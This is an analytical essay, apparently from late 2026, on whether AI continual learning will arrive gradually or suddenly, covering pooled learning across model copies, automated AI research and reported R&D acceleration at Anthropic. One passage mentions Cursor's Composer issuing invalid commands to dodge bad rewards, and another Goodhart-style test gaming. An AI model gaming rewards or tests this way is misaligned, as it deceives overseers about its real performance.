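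Pooling experience helps more when more of a job is the same everywhere. Patel argues that people underestimate company-specific skills, and that these differ from day to day even for one person. But employers often hire experienced people who know the occupation and have to learn the workplace. If employers accepted AI systems on the same terms, pooled experience might be enough to qualify the systems for many jobs quickly, even if they then adapted slowly to each workplace.

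Patel also expects diminishing returns. The first 1,000 AI consultants would each learn a great deal, but the next 1,000 would learn less, and he doubts that the millionth would often encounter something important that all the others had missed. He suggests that the benefit might follow a power law, in which each further improvement requires multiplying the number of copies. If every tenfold increase in copies halved the remaining mistakes, for example, going from one copy to 1,000 would cut mistakes to an eighth, and it would take a million copies to cut them to an eighth again.

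Diminishing returns limit the total gain from pooling, but they don't slow early progress. The largest gains would come from the first 1,000 copies, which a company could deploy in a day. Diminishing returns are therefore a stronger argument against endless runaway improvement than against a rapid initial jump.

A very large number of copies would also help with rare events. If a situation arises once in a million working days, 1,000 copies would meet it about once every three years, while a million copies would meet it about once a day. With a million copies, a learner that needed 100 examples could collect them in just over three months. This could be valuable in medicine, where a doctor may see a rare disease only once, but of little use in routine correspondence.

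Firms may refuse to let AI companies pool their data. Forethought points out that private data protects many businesses from competitors, and AI companies currently win customers by promising never to train on it. Forethought expects firms to become less resistant as the data becomes more valuable. An AI company could offer a very high price, or train a separate system that only the firm supplying the data may use. Once one firm in a competitive industry had such a system, its rivals would find it hard to keep refusing.

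A private system would learn more slowly, as Forethought acknowledges. If a firm had 20 copies in an occupation and shared no data with other firms, pooling corrections among its own copies would multiply its supply by 20 and add 26 points in the evenly spread model, compared with 60 points from pooling 1,000 copies across many firms. Data-sharing agreements could therefore affect the pace of arrival as much as a substantial improvement in the algorithm.

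### A discovery that reaches existing users

Many businesses already use AI models, so they could adopt a better learning algorithm without installing new machines. An AI company can replace the model on its own servers, and every customer who uses it gets the new version. Cursor already does this on a small scale when it releases an updated coding agent after five hours.

Patel thinks businesses have been slow to benefit from AI because present models lack important abilities. He rejects the common claim that the main reason is the time new technology takes to spread. A system that learned like a person would be easier to introduce than a new employee, since it could read a company's messages and documents in minutes. Hiring is also risky because an employer can't be sure how good an applicant is, whereas another copy of a tested AI would be as good as the first. Patel quotes Byrnes's argument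 that skilled immigrants join an unfamiliar economy quickly and that AGI could do the same.

The argument is persuasive for work that an AI can do with access to files and messages, but less so for work where the employer must first change who approves decisions or who is responsible for mistakes. Existing law already covers an immigrant accountant signing documents and losing her licence for misconduct. Such delays would affect when firms use AI for a job more than when AI becomes able to learn it.

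Patel also observes that people differ enormously in ability, while the copies of a model available at any given time are roughly equal. An employer with a few exceptional employees who learn a job in a week still has to find more people like them, but if one copy of a model can learn the job that fast, every copy can. An improvement that takes the model past the level an employer requires would therefore take all its copies past it at the same time.

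### If a full solution appeared at once

These advantages would matter most if someone discovered a complete solution without useful partial versions coming first. In his essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel predicted "a huge discontinuity in the value of the models" once developers solve continual learning. In December he conceded that a full solution appearing from nowhere would end the contest. He called this "game set match", a phrase he attributes to Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft. He forecasts gradual arrival because he expects partial solutions to come first.

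Kokotajlo also expects partial solutions, but he thinks a sudden improvement could follow them. In the *AI 2027* forecast, developers at first only update their models more often, from every few months to every month and then every week. Partway through 2027, after AI has sped up research, they find a more principled method that learns more like people do. He now expects this to take longer than the forecast suggested. If progress follows this sequence, forecasters could infer little from the steady early gains about how large the next one will be.

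Patel's argument also depends on companies releasing their partial solutions. A company might keep an early version private because it made dangerous mistakes or was worth more used internally than sold. Its researchers could then see the number of corrections fall from 100,000 to 10,000 to 1,000 over several years. If the company released only the last of these systems, everyone else would see the share of jobs that AI can learn rise from 20% to 60% at once.

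## Whether automated AI research could remove the limit quickly

A company with an unreleased learning system could also use its AI to improve that system. How much this would help depends on whether learning is limited by sample-inefficient algorithms or by weak feedback. Researchers can invent and test an algorithm inside a data centre, so if AI takes over the research, a better algorithm could come much sooner than past progress suggests. But feedback about a job has to come from the people who do the job or depend on it, and research in a data centre won't reveal, for example, that one manager sends appendices to legal.

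### From a data centre to most jobs

Forethought's essay on data bottlenecks, published in September 2026, argues that automated research would remove the limit. Forethought expects three phases. First, developers improve AI with roughly current methods until it matches people at AI research. Then AI improves its own software inside data centres with little new hardware, a phase Forethought calls a software intelligence explosion. Finally, AI learns thousands of specific jobs.

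With today's algorithms, the last phase might require millions of examples of every job, which could take years or decades to collect. Forethought expects automated researchers to have produced a much better algorithm by then, one that needs no more examples than a person does. A few months of ordinary, messy recordings of people at work would then be enough. If only one person has a skill, the AI would have to shadow that person. Forethought guesses that AI would learn to do most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion.

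Forethought lists four ways AI might reach human sample efficiency. The first is better training from scratch, though Forethought isn't sure this would be enough, because it is unclear how much the sample efficiency of language models has improved so far. The second is in-context learning, which Forethought thinks would need a model's context to hold internal "thoughts" instead of words. The third is learning from synthetic data, either by practising in simulations, as EfficientZero V2 does, or through self-distillation. If all of these failed, huge numbers of automated researchers could look for a new approach.

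The new algorithm would have been developed on digital tasks, many of them simulated, but would have to work in real offices. Forethought argues that learning algorithms carry over to new subjects even though trained networks don't. The human learning algorithm evolved only for life on the savannah, yet people have used it to learn string theory. AI companies could deliberately aim for this kind of transfer by developing an algorithm on coding and mathematics, testing it on the online game *World of Warcraft*, accounting software and government IT systems, and revising it until it worked on all of them.

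People invented string theory and accounting, and they designed office jobs for human learners, so it isn't surprising that humans can master them. An algorithm that automated researchers developed on simulated tasks wouldn't have this advantage, which makes the human example less reassuring than it seems. But the plan to test on very different tasks doesn't depend on that example.

### Practice that nobody has recorded

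*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that automating AI research would not quickly produce an AI that is good at everything. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Reed thinks an AI that improved itself in isolation would keep getting better at tests without getting much better at the work the tests are meant to measure.

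He starts from the claim that AI becomes good at what it can practise. He says that at Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI models, one engineer spends a week on each environment to correct a single observed failure. Developers wouldn't need to work this way if skills spread easily between tasks.

AI companies also lack data that shows how work is done in most fields. Programming is unusual because the code on the internet is the work itself. For most other jobs, the internet has descriptions and advice but no record of someone doing the job step by step. Reed compares this to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. He adds that Claude can write persuasive advice about the card game *Dominion* but isn't great at playing it.

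Reed argues that better sample efficiency doesn't solve this, because even a learner that needs a thousandth as much data learns nothing if there is none. He also doubts that simulation could supply the data, because automated researchers would struggle to tell whether simulated practice was working. On SWE-bench, a programming test, project maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that AI graders accept. Some information also doesn't exist until people act. A company learns what customers want by seeing whether they buy the product, and even a perfect simulator couldn't provide that information in advance.

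The last point is strong for elections and new products but weaker for routine work. The manager's marked-up memos from the past five years are probably still on her firm's server. AI companies don't have them, but a learner that needed only a few dozen could use them as soon as the firm gave permission. So for many jobs, Reed's "no data" means that the data belongs to somebody else. Reed himself concludes that firms with such data have more power than they realise.

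### Where the two arguments part

Reed and Forethought agree on more than their titles suggest. Reed mainly argues against the idea that an AI could leave the data centre already able to cure Alzheimer's disease or run a large company, which Forethought doesn't claim. Forethought's AI would leave the data centre knowing little about most jobs and then learn them from real examples. The objection that the AI would have no data doesn't rule out this plan, because it would have data by the time it needed it.

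Forethought and Reed disagree about an earlier step, whether researchers with only digital tasks can tell which of two algorithms would learn real jobs better. Forethought thinks they can, by checking how well each algorithm carries over from one kind of digital task to another. Reed doubts this near the end of his essay. He asks how anyone could perfect an algorithm for continual learning without the diverse set of real problems that evolution had to test it on.

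The researchers' test wouldn't have to be perfect. Suppose they try 1,000 algorithms and keep the one that scores best on digital tasks, and that both this score and the ability to learn real jobs follow a bell curve. The best score will be about 3.2 standard deviations above average. If the correlation between the two is 0.5, the chosen algorithm will on average be 1.6 standard deviations above average at learning real jobs, which is a large improvement, but if the correlation is 0.1, it will be only 0.3 above. Reed and Forethought in effect disagree about the size of this correlation. Researchers could start to estimate it now by ranking existing algorithms on both digital tasks and real jobs.

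The little evidence so far is mixed. Two algorithms can swap ranks even between digital tasks, as SDPO and the standard algorithm did between chemistry and biology. But these were fairly similar methods with modest differences, and an algorithm that learned from a thousandth as many examples would probably stand out on almost any test. An intensive search could also weaken the correlation by finding algorithms that exploit flaws in the test, much as Cursor's Composer learned to issue invalid commands to avoid bad rewards.

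In a data centre, it is easier to test whether a model retains a correction than whether it understood the correction. To test retention, researchers could correct a model's memo, give the model several hundred unrelated tasks and then ask for another memo. This wouldn't take long, because a model can do a month's work quickly. To test understanding, somebody has to know what the manager who gave the correction meant. Automated research therefore seems likely to make faster progress on forgetting than on misunderstanding.

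### Whether a slow learner can invent a fast one

Patel thinks that relying on automated AI research to remove the limit is close to circular. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he finds it very implausible that an automated researcher without a child's basic ability to learn would solve a problem that people have worked on for most of a century.

He also argues that AI companies don't act as if they believed in the plan. An automated AI researcher doesn't need to make consultants' slides, so he reasons that companies that pay experts to teach this skill must expect their models to remain poor at learning on the job. This is weaker evidence than the circularity, because consultants already pay for good slides, and a company that expected to automate research in three years would still want their money in the meantime.

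Kokotajlo replies in the comments that the automated researchers would only have to speed up ordinary research. Suppose continual learning is 10 to 20 years away at the current pace. If AI can write all the code within a few years, and is fairly good at analysing experiments and suggesting new ones, Kokotajlo thinks the remaining 5 to 15 years of work could take one to three years.

This answers the simplest version of Patel's objection, because people could still supply the ideas while AI did the rest. But the example requires research to go five times as fast. If people still had to do a fifth of the work at the old pace, research could go at most five times as fast, even if AI did everything else instantly. Kokotajlo's estimate therefore depends on how much of the search for a learning algorithm is coding and analysis, and how much is having the right idea.

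Once the research was under way, a subtler form of circularity could appear, which Forethought calls a paradigm tax. Today's models can work with the transformer because people have written millions of posts, tutorials and programs about it. If AI invented a replacement, the only material about it might be a few papers by the AI itself, and the next model would learn little from them because models learn so inefficiently. AI could then fall behind human researchers on methods it had just invented, even if it matched them on older ones. Developers could make up for the shortage by generating a large and varied body of training material about each new method. Forethought would be surprised if data problems of this kind more than doubled the length of the intelligence explosion.

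A reader of Forethought's newsletter thinks the problem could be more serious. Researchers need taste, a sense of which experiments are worth running, and they have to keep updating it as the field changes. The reader suggests that without roughly human sample efficiency, AI couldn't update its taste well enough for progress to keep accelerating. This seems to me the best version of Patel's objection, because AI could still speed up research on familiar methods and would have trouble only when the research moved far from them. An algorithm that learned as efficiently as a person might be very different from those methods.

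Kokotajlo also suggests a way around the limit that needs no new algorithm. The collective of AI agents he describes could need 1,000 times as much data as a person and still learn a job sooner, and it would manage its own training. If it noticed from customers' complaints that it lacked some skill, it might put the equivalent of thousands of engineers to work on suitable training environments and then update its models. The week that a Mechanize engineer spends on one failure would no longer matter much. But each environment would still need a way to recognise success, which is easier to build for reconciling accounts than for writing memos that suit a particular manager.

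In his reply to Patel's June 2025 essay, Greenblatt expected AI companies to fully automate AI research before AI matches the best human sample efficiency. He thought they could compensate for inefficient learning with many training environments and a lot of compute. AI research suits this approach unusually well because a program can score many of the experiments, and because the research happens inside the companies, so they don't have to ask anyone else for the data.

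If Greenblatt is right about the order, research will speed up before the search for a human-like learner is finished, so one could arrive suddenly even after years of slow progress. If the newsletter reader is right, people will have to do most of that search themselves, and automated research will come too late to shorten it much.

### The pace of research at Anthropic

Anthropic has published a threshold for how much AI speeds up its research. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the company meets this threshold if its models' capabilities are improving, or it expects them to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. AI's contribution, rather than more computing or other inputs, must also be a plausible cause of the speedup.

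In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it didn't believe its models had reached this point. METR wrote in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that it was plausible they already had. METR had spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing its staff. On 5 November it also published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

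The main evidence is a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause this. Its best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up, as Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate.

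Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning behind that guess. METR says Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but found it hard to say exactly how much.

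Five days after METR's report, Anthropic announced in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. In the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day before the filing, Anthropic says it doesn't consider that model to have met the threshold, although the assessment is uncertain.

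The speed-up surprised some close observers. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Forethought had roughly estimated that the pace of overall progress would double at about the time AI systems alone could do as much research as a company's human staff alone. Anthropic seems to have reached that pace while people still direct the work and AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself.

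Mowshowitz also notes that someone who looked only at released models could still argue that progress had continued at its old rate, apart from one jump. The acceleration becomes clear only when the chart includes unreleased models. This makes it more plausible that a company could develop a much better learner over many months while its customers noticed little change.

If research on learning algorithms sped up as much as the test scores have, Patel's estimate of five to ten more years for human-level continual learning would fall to two and a half to five. But METR's finding covers tasks that are easy to measure. A model can score much higher on such tests without getting better at remembering what a manager told it a month earlier.

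### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

Research could go twice as fast and then stay at that pace. To keep accelerating without more staff or computing, each improvement in AI would have to speed up research enough to produce a further improvement at least as large. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, express this condition as a product of three quantities:

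r × e × c > 1

Here r is the percentage by which algorithms become more efficient when research effort rises by 1%. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it at about 1, since efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled each year. The quantity e is the proportional increase in research effort from a model that scores one point higher on the Epoch index, and c measures how much the score rises as algorithms become more efficient. Based on past models, c appears to be about 6.5. The condition therefore holds if e is greater than 1/6.5, or about 15% per point. At that level, a one-point gain makes algorithms about 15% more efficient, which adds roughly one more point (6.5 × 0.15 ≈ 1).

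They then estimate the actual value from reports by Anthropic staff that they were about four times as productive with Claude as without it. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when the benefits were still close to zero. If productivity grew fourfold over those 16 points, it grew 9% per point, because 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4. Each point would then lead to a little over half a point more, which would lead to about a third of a point more, and so on until the effect died away.

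The conclusion is sensitive to the estimates used. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, not three. With that estimate, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to around 7%, so 9% would be more than enough. But staff probably overstate how much AI helps them. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, or at most about 4% per point over 16 points. In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and one of his co-authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

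The value of e is also probably rising. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic staff who use its best internal model rate themselves about 12 times as productive as without AI, double the gain they reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months before. If those ratings are accurate, the doubling would pass the 15% mark as long as the new model scored less than about 4.5 points higher than Mythos 5. But the ratings are hard to take at face value, because the company's models are improving only twice as fast. Experiments still need computing, and someone who writes code 12 times as fast may spend much of the day waiting for results.

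METR's finding of doubled progress doesn't establish whether the condition holds. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a similar model to show that progress can be rapid without feeding on itself, and that it can start feeding on itself before anyone sees it accelerate.

Even a self-sustaining acceleration might not make AI better at learning on the job. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help with AI research from the broad ones that matter in the rest of the economy. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, concentrated in work that a computer can check, such as software and mathematics. AI might get better at making training cheaper but remain poor at making the major breakthroughs that would let models learn efficiently in new settings.

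They also describe how a narrow acceleration could suddenly become a broad one. A system trying only to raise its test scores might discover a highly sample-efficient algorithm that updates a model's weights while people use it. That would require tests that reward lasting learning. Most tests that companies use to track progress give no credit for remembering a correction, so a system could raise its scores for years without looking for such an algorithm. A company that wanted automated researchers to look for one could start by measuring how many corrections each new model needs and how many it still follows after several hundred unrelated tasks.
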